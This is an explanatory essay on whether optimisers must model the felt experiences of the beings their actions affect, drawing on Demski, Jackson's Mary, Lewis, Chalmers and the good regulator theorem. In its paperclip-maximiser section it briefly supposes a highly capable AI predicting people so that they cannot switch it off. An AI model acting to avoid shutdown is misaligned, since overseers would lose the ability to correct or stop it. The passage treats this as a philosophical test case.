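# Whether an optimiser must model the experiences of the beings its actions affect

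## What the question asks

An optimiser is a process or agent that reliably pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high on some measure. Examples include a thermostat holding a bedroom at 19 degrees, a chess program, a breeder selecting for heavier chickens, and the evolutionary process that produced chickens. Many optimisers act on beings that feel, such as the sleeper in the bedroom, who can be cold, or the chicken, which can be in pain. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much an optimiser has to model such feelings to succeed by its own measure.

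A state is an experience, or a phenomenal state, if there is something it is like to be in it. In *The value of consciousness*, Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) give the examples of tasting honey and feeling the pain of having one's leg crushed by a boulder. They contrast such states with the sensitivity of a smoke detector, which reacts to its surroundings but, in their view, feels nothing. Some of the disagreement about optimisers and experience is substantive, but much of it comes from people using "optimiser", "model" and "must" to mean different things.

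### Selection, control and planning

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A selection process produces a candidate, receives a score for it, and tries again. Simulated annealing, a standard method of computer search, is an example. It might try one set of weights for a neural network after another, and only the final set matters. A controller has no trial runs. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors, steering and only one flight, so each correction changes which corrections are still available. A thermostat is a simpler controller that compares a reading with a target and switches the heating on or off.

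A chess program combines control and selection. It is a controller because it plays a single game in which every move counts, but before each move it runs a selection process, using a model of the game to generate and score many continuations. Demski describes this design as the best known way to build a very powerful controller. Such systems can be called planning agents because they choose an action by predicting what it would lead to.

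Demski offers the division as a rough clustering, and by the end of the essay he half suspects that it works better for classifying ways of analysing systems than for classifying the systems themselves. The division matters for the question about experience because a selection process tries a bad option and it fails, whereas a planning agent rejects the option only if it fails in the agent's model. Any gap in the model can therefore let a bad option through.

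Nesse and Schulkin (2019) explain in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* how natural selection produced pain. Sensitivity to pain varies from person to person, and genetic differences account for about 40 per cent of the variation, so selection can act on it. People born without the capacity for pain accumulate damage to their skin and joints, partly because they never make the small shifts of posture that relieve pressure on tissue, and they tend to die early.

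Too much sensitivity does less harm than too little, and Nesse and Schulkin use this to explain why so much ordinary pain looks excessive. Their "smoke detector principle" says that the best threshold produces many false alarms when a response does much less harm than the injury it guards against. As an invented example, suppose a bout of pain reduces an animal's reproductive success by 1 unit, an injury reduces it by 100, and the pain always prevents the injury. The pain then benefits the animal on average whenever the chance of injury without it is above 1 in 100. For an animal right at that threshold, 99 out of 100 bouts happen when there would have been no injury anyway.

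Natural selection does not represent probabilities, losses or pain. Animals with badly set thresholds simply left fewer descendants. Selection did not favour comfort either. Nesse and Schulkin stress that it shapes organisms to maximise reproduction, and one American in ten reports severe chronic back pain.

In *Turing Indistinguishability and the Blind Watchmaker* (2000), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad takes up Richard Dawkins's image of natural selection as a blind watchmaker and adds that the watchmaker can't read minds either. An animal with an injured leg benefits from sparing the leg and avoiding whatever injured it. Harnad asks what the animal would lose if the same internal machinery detected the damage, spared the leg and learned the lesson without the animal feeling anything. He answers that it would lose nothing selection could act on, because selection acts only on differences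 in survival and reproduction.

Moncoucy and colleagues dispute this. A hand jerks away from a hot stove before the burn hurts, so the reflex doesn't require the pain. They argue that the unpleasantness afterwards gives the animal a reason not to touch the stove again. They cite pain asymbolia, a condition in which patients can tell where an injury is but do not mind it, and fail to protect themselves even from lasting harm. This is good evidence that minding an injury helps people protect themselves, but weaker evidence that the felt quality contributes anything beyond the underlying brain processes, because the lesions that typically cause asymbolia change those processes too. Moncoucy and colleagues accept that the same functions without feeling are logically possible.

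Selection may have kept felt pain because it helped animals survive, as Moncoucy and colleagues suggest, or the feeling may have come along with the machinery that helped them, as Harnad suggests. Either way, selection produced its result without representing what pain is like, so optimising does not in itself require a model of experience.

Natural selection worked through enormous numbers of trials instead of a model, and the failures were animals that died or left no offspring. A controller with one path to follow cannot succeed that way, and neither can a planning agent that acts once in the real world. Each needs either a signal that tracks what matters or a model that predicts it. The bedroom thermostat has a signal because somebody who knows what being cold is like chose 19 degrees beforehand. The hard cases are controllers and planning agents whose success depends on how feeling beings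 respond, and for which nobody has found a comparable number.

### Three ways of knowing about one dog

A dog flinches from a raised hand. An observer, human or machine, could know about this in quite different ways.

A behavioural model of a dog maps situations to the dog's actions without representing any inner state. For example, it might predict that the dog will flinch when someone raises a hand and approach when someone holds food out low. Such a model can be very detailed, with a probability for every response and separate entries for each person who enters the room.

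A functional model predicts the dog's actions from inner states defined by their causes and effects. Someone has hit this dog, so it now expects to be hit again. That expectation causes fear, which makes the dog run if the door is open and perhaps bite if it is cornered. An observer with this model can reasonably guess how the dog will react to a rolled-up newspaper, even if the dog has never seen one. In this model, "fear" means whatever brain state has these causes and effects. The model leaves open whether the dog feels anything when it is in that state.

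Phenomenal knowledge is knowledge of what the dog's fear is like for the dog. People usually gain this kind of knowledge by having the experience themselves, which they can't do with a dog's fear.

Pain research uses both experience and behavioural evidence to define pain. *Pain* (2023), an article on how pain shows in behaviour, cites a definition of human pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience linked to actual or potential tissue damage. The article notes that definitions for other animals instead propose behavioural signals that observers may interpret as pain.

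A functional model with a single variable called "pain" makes bad predictions about patients with asymbolia, because it ties noticing an injury to minding it. The predictions improve if the model has one variable for the detection of tissue damage, which physiologists call nociception, and another for how much the patient minds. The model is still functional, since both variables are defined by their causes and effects. A modeller could keep refining it this way for a very long time. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether such refinements would ever amount to knowing what pain is like.

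The claim that an optimiser must "model the dog's fear" could mean that it needs a functional model of the fear or that it needs phenomenal knowledge of it. The first claim is fairly easy to defend for a machine that has to handle frightened dogs, but that task does not obviously support the second, which needs a separate argument.

### What "must" can mean

Imagine a machine in a veterinary clinic whose goal is to draw blood from a particular dog without getting bitten. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features of the situation affect whether the dog bites, such as whether a hand is above its head, whether the door is shut, and whether a stranger is present. These features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations.

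If "must" means necessary in principle, even for an agent with unlimited data and computing power, then the machine need not model the dog's fear. A table filled in by trial, with one row for each combination of features, would contain everything the machine needs without mentioning fear. The features would have to include the dog's history, since a blow last week affects whether the dog bites today, but that would only make the table bigger.

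If the machine has only a fortnight, it cannot fill the table, which would take 728 days at one trial a minute, day and night. The dog would also have changed long before the end. But if the twenty features work mainly by frightening the dog, and it bites when its fear passes some threshold, the machine needs only one weight for each feature and one number for the threshold. It can estimate those 21 numbers from far fewer encounters. A machine that has only the fortnight and lacks such a model will get bitten more often. A model is instrumentally necessary in this sense when an agent without it does worse at its own goal than it otherwise could. Demski makes the general point about search. When checking an option takes almost no resources, a process can check them all and pick the best, but as checking takes more resources, more depends on choosing cleverly the first time.

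The 21 numbers describe a functional state but not what the fear is like, and the example gives no reason to think that adding another number would change that.

Finally, if the machine has a good muzzle for the dog, it can take its blood sample without being bitten, whether the dog is calm or terrified. A model of the dog's fear would still be useful because it might spare everyone a struggle, but the machine no longer needs it to reach its goal.

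The answer went from "no" to "yes" to "it would help" because the machine's budget and equipment changed, while the dog and its fear stayed the same. Somebody who shows that a table could do the job in principle has therefore shown very little about a machine with two weeks to learn. Likewise, the fact that every practical system uses some model of fear would not show that every possible system needs one.

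The answer also depends on the goal. If the clinic wants the dog calm, not just still, the muzzle no longer helps. A dog frozen with fright and a dog at ease may look similar on camera, and a machine that represents neither fear nor anything that tracks it cannot detect whether it is succeeding.

### The paperclip maximiser and the orthogonality thesis

The clearest test case is an agent whose goal does not mention feelings. One example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined, highly capable agent whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) says an artificial mind could have the goal of maximising paperclips, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the decimals of pi for ever. He thinks a machine with a goal like these would be easier to build than one with human values.

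Knowledge of suffering is useful to an agent that values only paperclips if it helps the agent make more paperclips. That knowledge is useless on a lifeless asteroid, but on a planet whose inhabitants might switch the agent off, it has a strong reason to predict what they will do. The dispute is over whether predicting them requires modelling their experiences.

The example illustrates what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point represents a possible agent. He allows that a very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and that an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for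 long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, and Bostrom expressly does not claim that it would be easy to give a powerful system whatever goal one likes.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and much of his defence of the orthogonality thesis depends on that definition. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and so would accept great suffering on a Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly around it. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully grasped them, he argues, the thesis could still hold if an agent can be superb at prediction and planning while lacking whatever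 it takes to grasp those facts.

Suppose nobody could know what agony is like and remain indifferent to it. A brilliant paperclip maximiser would still be possible if it could predict suffering beings well enough without that knowledge, say with a very good functional model. If good prediction did require the knowledge, the orthogonality thesis would be weakened, though not necessarily refuted. Bostrom also suggests that a sufficiently strong standing desire could drive an agent to any course of action, and a desire for paperclips might then outweigh whatever motive the knowledge brought.

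David Pearce, a philosopher who argues for abolishing suffering, holds in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), a collection of his forum posts, that understanding takes more than modelling and prediction. In his view, an agent that does not know what suffering is like is ignorant of part of the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied in the comments under the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) that a system can predict suffering without feeling it, and still not miss any fact it could use. Pearce concedes that a "narrow" superintelligence might turn people into paperclips with no insight into what this meant for them, so they disagree partly about whether such a machine should be called a "superintelligence".

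## What knowing how an experience feels adds to knowing what it does

Pearce and Yudkowsky could both be right about an agent that does not know what suffering is like, because there may be facts about experience that no functional model contains, and those facts may make no difference to what anybody does.

### Mary and Fred

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, the philosopher Frank Jackson (1982) gives the best-known argument that there are facts about how experiences feel that physical information leaves out. He imagines a scientist called Mary who lives in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision and acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thinks it obvious that she learns what seeing them is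 like. Since she already had all the physical information, he concludes that some information isn't physical, and that physicalism, the view that all of it is, is false. He calls the properties she learns about "qualia". The hurtfulness of pain is another example.

Jackson's "physical information" includes the functional role of every brain state, so Mary already has a complete functional model of colour vision before her release. She knows how light from the sky acts on the retina, and how the nervous system then makes a person's vocal cords contract and produce the sentence "The sky is blue". She can therefore predict what people do and say about colours as well as possible before she has seen any herself.

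In Jackson's less famous example, Fred sees two colours where everyone else sees red. He sorts ripe tomatoes into two heaps, and if someone shuffles them while he is blindfolded, he makes the same two heaps again once the blindfold is off. Physiologists find that his eyes separate two groups of wavelengths at the red end of the spectrum. Nobody else knows what the extra colour looks like, but anyone who can measure the light from a tomato can predict which heap Fred will put it in.

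The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes an older thought experiment of the same kind. In 1958 Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian with no sense of compassion or piety watching people commemorate an armistice. Feigl allowed that the Martian could predict every response, including everything people said, but thought it would still lack the imagery and empathy that come from having had such feelings. Feigl only assumed that the Martian could predict everything, as Jackson did with Mary, so neither story is evidence that anyone could.

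### Whether seeing red would improve Mary's predictions

David Lewis thought that Mary gains no information when she leaves the room. In the *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) argues that knowing what an experience is like consists in being able to recognise it, imagine it, and predict one's own behaviour by imagining it. In his example, someone who has tasted Vegemite, a yeast-based spread, can easily tell whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lessons in physiology don't give anyone that ability.

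If Lewis is right, seeing red gives Mary a new way of making predictions, but whether it gives her any new predictions depends on what else she can do. Lewis compares people to a device that stores facts and reasons with them, and that also recognises patterns by making a template of each one it meets. If the device has a full description of a pattern but no template, it has the information in a form it can't use. Jackson's Mary has whatever reasoning ability the thought experiment requires, so she could presumably have worked out from facts about her own tongue and brain whether she would want the second helping, whereas an ordinary scientist would have to taste the food to find out.

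Many critics reject Lewis's view that knowing what an experience is like is just having certain abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Earl Conee's example of a person who cannot imagine colours but knows what green is like while staring at something green. Brie Gertler objects that people can recognise an experience of red because they know what it is like, so the knowledge explains the ability and cannot be the same thing. If these critics are right, phenomenal knowledge is distinct from the ability to predict with it, and Conee's person has the knowledge but little of the ability. Phenomenal knowledge would then be less closely tied to prediction than Lewis thought.

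A more popular reply among physicalists is that Mary does gain factual knowledge, but of a fact she already knew. When she sees red, she acquires a phenomenal concept, which is a way of thinking about an experience that, according to most defenders of this reply, is available only to people who have had it. She can now think "seeing a tomato is like *this*", but she already knew the physical fact that makes this thought true, in the language of neuroscience. In David Papineau's version, every new belief of this kind has the same factual content as one of her old beliefs. She could therefore already have made any forecast that follows from the fact.

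That last step needs care, because knowing an old fact in a new way can change what a person expects. In the encyclopedia's example, John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and believes he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he realises "I am in Amsterdam", he learns no new fact about where anyone is, but he will expect to see something different outside the front door. Mary might gain something comparable. Once she connects "this" experience with the brain state in her textbooks, she can tell that she is in that state without using a scanner, but she learns nothing new about how other people will behave.

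Martine Nida-Rümelin's variation on the story separates having an experience from knowing which causes and effects go with it. Her character Marianna leaves the black-and-white room for one that contains abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, but nothing whose colour she could know in advance. After someone shows her four coloured slides, she knows what each colour is like, but she can't tell which of them other people see when they look at a cloudless sky. She can't yet use this knowledge to predict anything about other people, because she can't connect it with any cause or effect. To make predictions with it, she has to connect it to a functional model.

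Jackson himself came to reject the knowledge argument in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he argues that seeing red leaves a memory trace, which sustains a person's knowledge of what seeing red is like. Mary's change from not knowing to knowing therefore has a purely physical explanation. He thinks people should not hold opinions that go beyond what the best theory of those opinions' causes requires, so Mary has no grounds for thinking that she has discovered anything non-physical.

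Jackson still had to explain why nearly everyone feels that Mary has learned something new. Functional facts usually take work to establish. A traveller who lands in Chicago has to gather records to find out whether the weather is typical for the season, and nobody can see at a glance that a drug slows the progression of AIDS. Jackson suggests that sensory experience is a rare exception, a "quick and easy" way of getting functional information about what is going on inside us. Because the information arrives all at once, it seems to be about something simple and non-physical. On this account, Mary gains a faster way of getting facts she could already work out.

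Even in 1982, when he believed in non-physical qualia, Jackson held that they make no difference to the physical world. His change of mind therefore hardly affects Mary's forecasts, though it matters a great deal for physicalism. Daniel Dennett denies that Mary would learn anything. He thinks that with complete physical knowledge she would know what to expect, and if someone handed her a blue banana as a trick, she would notice that it was the wrong colour. Most philosophers doubt this. If Dennett is right, though, anyone with complete physical knowledge also has phenomenal knowledge, and a perfect predictor would have it whether or not it needed it.

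### The argument from causal closure

Jackson and Feigl took their characters' predictive powers for granted. The reason to think physical knowledge could be enough for prediction is a principle called the causal closure of the physical world.

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Behaviour consists of physical events, such as limbs moving and vocal cords vibrating.
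3. The predictor knows the relevant physical causes and laws, and can work out what follows from them.
4. So phenomenal knowledge cannot make its predictions of behaviour more accurate.

Philosophers more often use closure to argue that mental events are physical. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* sets out that argument, which also assumes that some mental events have physical effects and that those effects do not generally have two separate sufficient causes. The argument about prediction needs neither assumption. Suppose that a burn produces both a brain state and a non-physical pain, and that either would be enough to make the victim scream. A predictor can still forecast the scream from the brain state alone.

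This makes the argument about prediction harder to reject. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) treats the puzzle about mental causation as a set of claims that cannot all be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes which claim each position rejects. Epiphenomenalists deny that mental events have physical effects, reductionists deny that the mental is anything over and above the physical, and compatibilists accept that one event can have both a full physical cause and a mental one. All three can keep closure. Only interactionist dualists, who believe that a non-physical mind acts on the brain, have to reject it.

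### Whether the premises hold

Closure looks too strong if some physical events happen by chance. *The Metaphysics of Emergence* therefore states it in terms of probability: prior physical events and laws alone fix the objective probability of every physical event. This version is just as good for a predictor. Suppose that the physical facts give a patient a 0.7 chance of pulling her hand away from a needle. Score a forecast *q* by its squared error, counting 1 if she pulls away and 0 if she doesn't. The average score is

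0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)²

and the lowest possible average is 0.21, when *q* is 0.7. A forecaster who vividly knows what the needle feels like, and for that reason says 0.8, will score 0.22 on average, which is slightly worse.

Closure is also an empirical claim and could turn out to be false. Chalmers (1996), in *The Conscious Mind*, defends a kind of dualism without disputing closure. He mentions Avi Elitzur, who argues that because people talk about consciousness, the laws of physics must be incomplete. Chalmers objects that this would mean physicists are wrong in their own domain.

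Suppose Elitzur is right that non-physical pain acts on neurons. A predictor that used only physics would make mistakes, but it could correct them by adding a variable for the missing cause, much as astronomers inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The variable would stand for something with certain causes and effects, so the model would still be functional. Chalmers similarly argues that even if non-physical entities acted on the brain, the fact that they were *felt* would add nothing to the explanation of what they did. An interactionist might argue that pain has its effects because of how it feels, so anyone who knew the feeling could predict them. That knowledge might help with a wholly new kind of pain, but for a familiar one, records of what people do when they have it would be enough.

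It is fairly safe to assume that behaviour is physical, although some descriptions of behaviour go beyond the physical. For example, a sound might count as a sincere complaint only if the person making it feels something. The sound itself is still physical, and so is the hand on the off switch, which is what would affect how many paperclips a paperclip maximiser could make.

The premise limits the conclusion to goals that concern physical outcomes. In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could see the structure of atoms. The archangel could predict what ammonia would do to the lining of a human nose and to the olfactory nerves, but Broad thought he could not predict what it would smell like unless he had smelled it or someone had told him. If Broad is right, a machine whose goal was to make rooms smell pleasant would need to know which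 brain states go with which smells, and physics alone doesn't supply that information. But someone might tell the machine, as Broad allowed for his archangel, and it could then use the information without knowing what any of the smells was like.

The weakest premise is the one about the predictor. No real agent has the complete physical facts about a brain, or could calculate what follows from them if it did. Write *B* for what a person does next, *P* for the complete physical state of everything relevant, and *E* for the person's experience. Closure implies that

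Pr(*B* | *P*, *E*) = Pr(*B* | *P*)

so learning about the experience changes nothing once the physical state is known. A real agent has only a rough summary of the physical state, *S*, and Pr(*B* | *S*, *E*) can differ a great deal from Pr(*B* | *S*), because the experience may carry information about the brain that the summary left out.

For example, suppose 100 patients had surgery this morning. Fifty are in severe pain, and 45 of them will ask for a painkiller. The other fifty are in mild pain, and 5 of them will ask. If the nurse's records show only that the patients had surgery, she can do no better than give each one a 50 per cent chance of asking. If she finds out how bad a patient's pain is, she can change that to 90 per cent for severe pain or 10 per cent for mild pain.

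The pain can help predict the request even if it doesn't cause it. Jackson used a similar case to defend the idea that qualia have no effects. In a Western, Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and then John Wayne's head moves in the same direction. Neither image causes the other, since the film and the projector produce both. A viewer can still use the fist to predict the head's movement, but someone who has already looked through the reel doesn't need to.

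The objection that nobody can compute behaviour from physics is correct. It shows that real agents may have good use for information *about* experiences, but not that they need phenomenal knowledge. Learning that the pain was severe helped the nurse, but she could have used the same percentages if she had never felt pain, and so could a machine with a variable for severity. Chalmers argues that such a substitute is always available, because a functional state accompanies every experience. When a concertgoer sighs at an exquisite passage, one can explain the sigh by what she heard and how her brain responded, without mentioning how the music felt to her. If he is right, an agent with too little computing power to predict behaviour from physics should look for a better functional model. Knowing what the experience is like may be one way to get it.

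### What each theory of consciousness implies

A perfect functional model correctly represents every cause and effect of a being's inner states that bears on its behaviour. Theories of consciousness disagree much more about what such a model would leave out than about whether the omission could make its predictions wrong.

| Theory | What an experience is | What a perfect functional model would miss | Could the omission change a prediction of behaviour? |
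|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theory | A particular kind of brain state | Which physical state has the causes and effects in the model | No, provided that the model covers the effects of drugs and injuries |
| Functionalism | A state with certain causes and effects | Nothing | No |
| Epiphenomenalism | A non-physical by-product of brain processes | The experience itself | No |
| Interactionist dualism | A non-physical state that acts on the brain | How that state feels | No, but a model that left out the state's effects would go wrong |
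| Russellian monism | The inner nature of the things whose structure physics describes | That inner nature | No |
| Illusionism | Nothing of the kind that introspection suggests | Nothing | No, but a model that left out people's belief in such experiences would go wrong |

For identity theory, the answer depends on how much the word "perfect" covers. Lewis imagined Martians who feel pain although their insides are nothing like ours. In his example, human pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, while Martian pain is the inflation of cavities in the feet (Alward 2004, *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*). The Martian winces and complains as a human does, so a model that covered only everyday causes and effects would treat the two alike. It would predict that a local anaesthetic would quiet them both, when it might do nothing for the Martian. To predict this correctly, the model must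 include some physiology, but it doesn't need to represent what either pain feels like.

Epiphenomenalists have to explain why evolution would produce feelings that do nothing, a puzzle close to the one Harnad raised about the injured animal. Jackson answered in 1982 that natural selection also produces by-products. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but a warm coat has to be heavy. He suggested that qualia likewise come with brain processes that help an animal survive. If so, a model that includes the brain processes already includes everything that affects behaviour.

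Physics describes what an electron does but not what it is in itself. Russellian monists propose that it is, in itself, experience or something from which experience arises. Experience would then be part of what causes physical events, but a predictor would still need information only about what things do. A chess program, for example, can forecast a game without any information about whether the pieces are wood or ivory. Chalmers argues along these lines that Russellian monism gives experience a kind of causal relevance without making it relevant to explaining behaviour.

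### Mad pain

Lewis's Martian has the ordinary causes and effects of pain in an unusual body. His madman is a human being whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no inclination to make it stop. Lewis wanted to say that both are in pain, and *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) describes him as trying to steer between simple functionalism and simple identity theory. A simple functionalist has to deny that the madman is in pain, because his state doesn't do what pain does, and a simple identity theorist has to deny that the Martian is, because it has the wrong kind of body.

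Someone who predicts the madman's behaviour by imagining pain will do badly, because she will expect him to cry out or beg for help, and he will snap his fingers instead. A functional model of the average human will fail in the same way. A functional model of the madman himself will work, and it will work equally well if its builder doesn't know that he is in pain. Knowing what pain is like and knowing that he has it both make the prediction worse, unless the predictor also knows how unusually pain works in him.

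Lewis's solution was that pain is whatever state plays the usual role of pain in a given population. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that makes *other* humans wince. Oddly, this means that two beings with the same inner workings could differ in whether they are in pain because they belong to different populations. That difference could not show up in their behaviour.

Mad pain is an invented case, and a functionalist can deny that it is possible. If it is possible, it is a serious problem for an optimiser that aims to relieve suffering, because a model could predict the madman's every movement without showing that he needed help.

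### Reports about experience

A predictor also has to forecast what people say about their experiences. Patients rate their pain out of ten, and philosophers write books claiming that science can't explain the taste of coffee. If experience helps explain anything people do, one would expect it to help explain these reports. People usually say there is water in a glass partly because there is, and presumably they say "I am in pain" partly because they are in pain.

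Chalmers thinks that consciousness doesn't help explain people's judgements about it, and he calls the resulting difficulty the paradox of phenomenal judgement. It arises from four claims that he finds individually hard to deny: the physical world is causally closed; judgements about consciousness, in the sense of the brain states and sounds involved, follow logically from the physical facts; consciousness itself does not; and people know that they are conscious. If physical facts fully explain why someone judges that she is conscious, but don't imply that she is, then her consciousness seems irrelevant to the judgement, and it is hard to see how the judgement could be knowledge.

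Chalmers illustrates this with his zombie twin, an imagined being physically identical to him but without experience. The twin writes chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness and says he especially loves deep greens and purples. Chalmers thinks zombies are logically possible, though he does not think they exist. The physical processes that explain the twin's typing also occur in Chalmers, so a predictor that could forecast one's book word for word could also forecast the other's.

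The paradox is therefore more of a problem for people who want to justify their beliefs about their own minds than for anyone who wants to predict those beliefs. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* tries to justify them by appealing to acquaintance, a direct awareness of one's own experience. Acquaintance could make the beliefs better justified without changing what people say. Denying one of Chalmers's claims does little to make phenomenal knowledge useful for prediction either. For instance, if consciousness follows logically from the physical facts, experience is relevant to reports as memory is to behaviour. Neuroscientists could explain someone's actions without using the word "memory", but their account would still cover her memory. In the same way, a complete physical account of a report would cover the experience.

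A predictor still has to account for what people think about their own minds. To forecast the philosopher's book, a functional model has to represent how she represents herself. Chalmers sketches how talk about consciousness might arise in an artificial agent that perceives its surroundings and can reflect on what it perceives. The agent would probably have some concept of itself, and it would have much more direct access to its own perceptions and thoughts than to anyone else's. He suspects that such a system would make judgements about consciousness much like ours. Someone who left those features out of a model because they considered consciousness unreal would predict people's conversation very poorly.

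### Imagination as a shortcut

Phenomenal knowledge still has the use that Lewis pointed out. Suppose a woman wants to know whether a friend with toothache will come to dinner. She imagines having toothache and finds that she would rather stay at home, so she expects him to cancel. This takes a few seconds and she needs no theory of toothache, because in effect she uses her own brain as a working model of his. Building a functional model from scratch would require many observations of people with toothache.

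Lewis claimed only that people can predict *themselves* in this way. The method works on other people only as far as they are similar to the person predicting, which is not guaranteed. It fails with the madman and with Fred, who sees an extra colour that nobody else can imagine, and perhaps with bats, which navigate by sonar. Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that humans cannot know what that is like, but a zoologist can still predict where a bat will fly.

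With ten minutes to decide and no records to consult, the woman might well do worse without her memory of toothache, so phenomenal knowledge may be instrumentally necessary for her. Optimisers in general do not need it, because a system with records of ten thousand toothaches could make the same forecast without it. Experiments would have to establish how well people who lack an experience can predict those who have it.

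An agent also doesn't need to have had the experience to use the shortcut. Lewis allowed that counterfeit traces of tasting Vegemite would work as well as real ones, and Jackson came to agree that false memory traces would be enough. An engineer who understood the brain well enough might therefore build the same capacity into a machine that had never had toothache. Whether the machine would feel anything when using it is a separate question. If the machine already forecast dinner cancellations accurately from its records, the capacity would add little, except perhaps speed.

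## What a successful agent has to represent

A functional model may be enough to predict what a being does, but an agent can sometimes succeed without predicting it. The machine in the veterinary clinic could draw blood from a muzzled dog without modelling the dog's fear. Since 1970, several groups of researchers have tried to prove that an agent which succeeds at a task must have a model of the things the task depends on. Their theorems about which states an agent must represent can apply to fear, even though they don't mention feelings, because a frightened animal is in a different state from a calm one.

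### The good regulator theorem

The most influential of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anyone who designs a controller has to build a model. They thought the proof would also give neurology a theoretical basis, because the brain is a regulator that keeps the organism alive.

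Their set-up has a system, a regulator, and an outcome that depends on what both of them do. In the clinic, the system is the dog, the regulator is the machine, and the outcome might be a blood sample or a bite. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

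where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

Suppose that when the dog is frightened, the machine sometimes does something that leads to a sample and sometimes something that leads to a bite. It can lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing, when the dog is frightened, whichever of the two is more common overall, even if that is the bite. So a regulator with the lowest possible entropy always produces the same outcome in a given state of the system. It may still choose at random between two actions that lead to that outcome, but this randomness doesn't lower the entropy, and the simplest regulator does without it. The simplest regulator's action is therefore a function of the system's state, which is why Conant and Ashby call it a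 model of the system.

The theorem in Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper proves much less than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other, needlessly complicated regulators may be just as successful, and the theorem doesn't show that those are models. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) conclude that the 1970 paper doesn't establish its claim about *every* good regulator, a complaint bloggers had made since 2016.

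The word "model" also means very little here, because a model can be a function that gives the same value everywhere, as *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out. If the clinic's machine muzzles every dog and always gets its sample, the entropy is zero and the machine counts as a model of dogs, even though it treats every dog the same way. The proof also doesn't require the machine to find anything out, because it treats the regulator's action as a response to the system's actual state. A real machine would have to judge from posture or heart rate whether a dog was frightened.

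Outcomes can have low entropy and still be bad. A broken heater that leaves a bedroom at 4 degrees every night scores as well on entropy as a thermostat that keeps it at 19. Conant and Ashby mention other measures, such as whether the outcome falls within a set of good ones, but their proof uses entropy.

Their paper does usefully distinguish correcting errors from acting on causes. A cow's brain has a centre that generates heat when the blood cools, but the cow seldom relies on it, because nerves in the skin detect cold air and the body responds before the blood temperature drops. A regulator that waits for an error can never remove all the variation in the outcome, since the error has to happen before the regulator can respond. Similarly, a dog handler who reacts only to flinching acts after the dog is already frightened, and needs to know what causes the fear in order to prevent it.

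### Keeping what would change the decision

In a later, corrected version of the theorem, the regulator gets its information in two rounds. It first sees some evidence about the system and must choose what to store. It then learns its task and must act on what it stored, without going back to the evidence.

Suppose the clinic's machine watches each dog in the waiting room, and a vet then assigns it a task, such as drawing blood. A frightened dog will bite unless it is muzzled. The penalty is 10 for a bite and 1 for using a muzzle. Let p be the probability, given what the machine saw, that this dog is frightened. The average penalty without a muzzle is 10p, so the machine should use one when p is above 0.1. If drawing blood is the only task, the machine needs to store only whether p is above or below 0.1.

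The vet might ask for a nail trim instead. A frightened dog thrashes, which also carries a penalty of 10, and the only remedy is a sedative with a penalty of 4. The machine should use the sedative when p is above 0.4, so it now has to store whether p is below 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.4, or above 0.4. Each new task with a different threshold divides the range further, and with enough tasks the machine has to store p itself.

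The repaired theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the regulator acts as well as its evidence allows, that it stores no more than it has to, and that whenever two sets of evidence support different probabilities for the system's state, at least one possible task has a different best action in the two cases. What the regulator stores must then be equivalent to the full set of probabilities. The regulator can use any code that distinguishes the same cases, so it doesn't need to label anything "fear".

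This is a more convincing sense of "model", because the regulator stores information about the system and uses it later. The limit on storage matters, though, because a machine with unlimited memory could save the whole video of the waiting room and estimate p only when a task required it. It would perform just as well without having modelled the dog in advance.

The repair also implies that an agent has to keep information about an animal's fear if that information would change the agent's best action in some task it might face.

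### Beliefs supplied by an observer

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their jobs with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues try to reconcile these agents with the claim that every good regulator has a model. They redefine what it means to have a model, treating it as part of an interpretation that an observer places on the agent.

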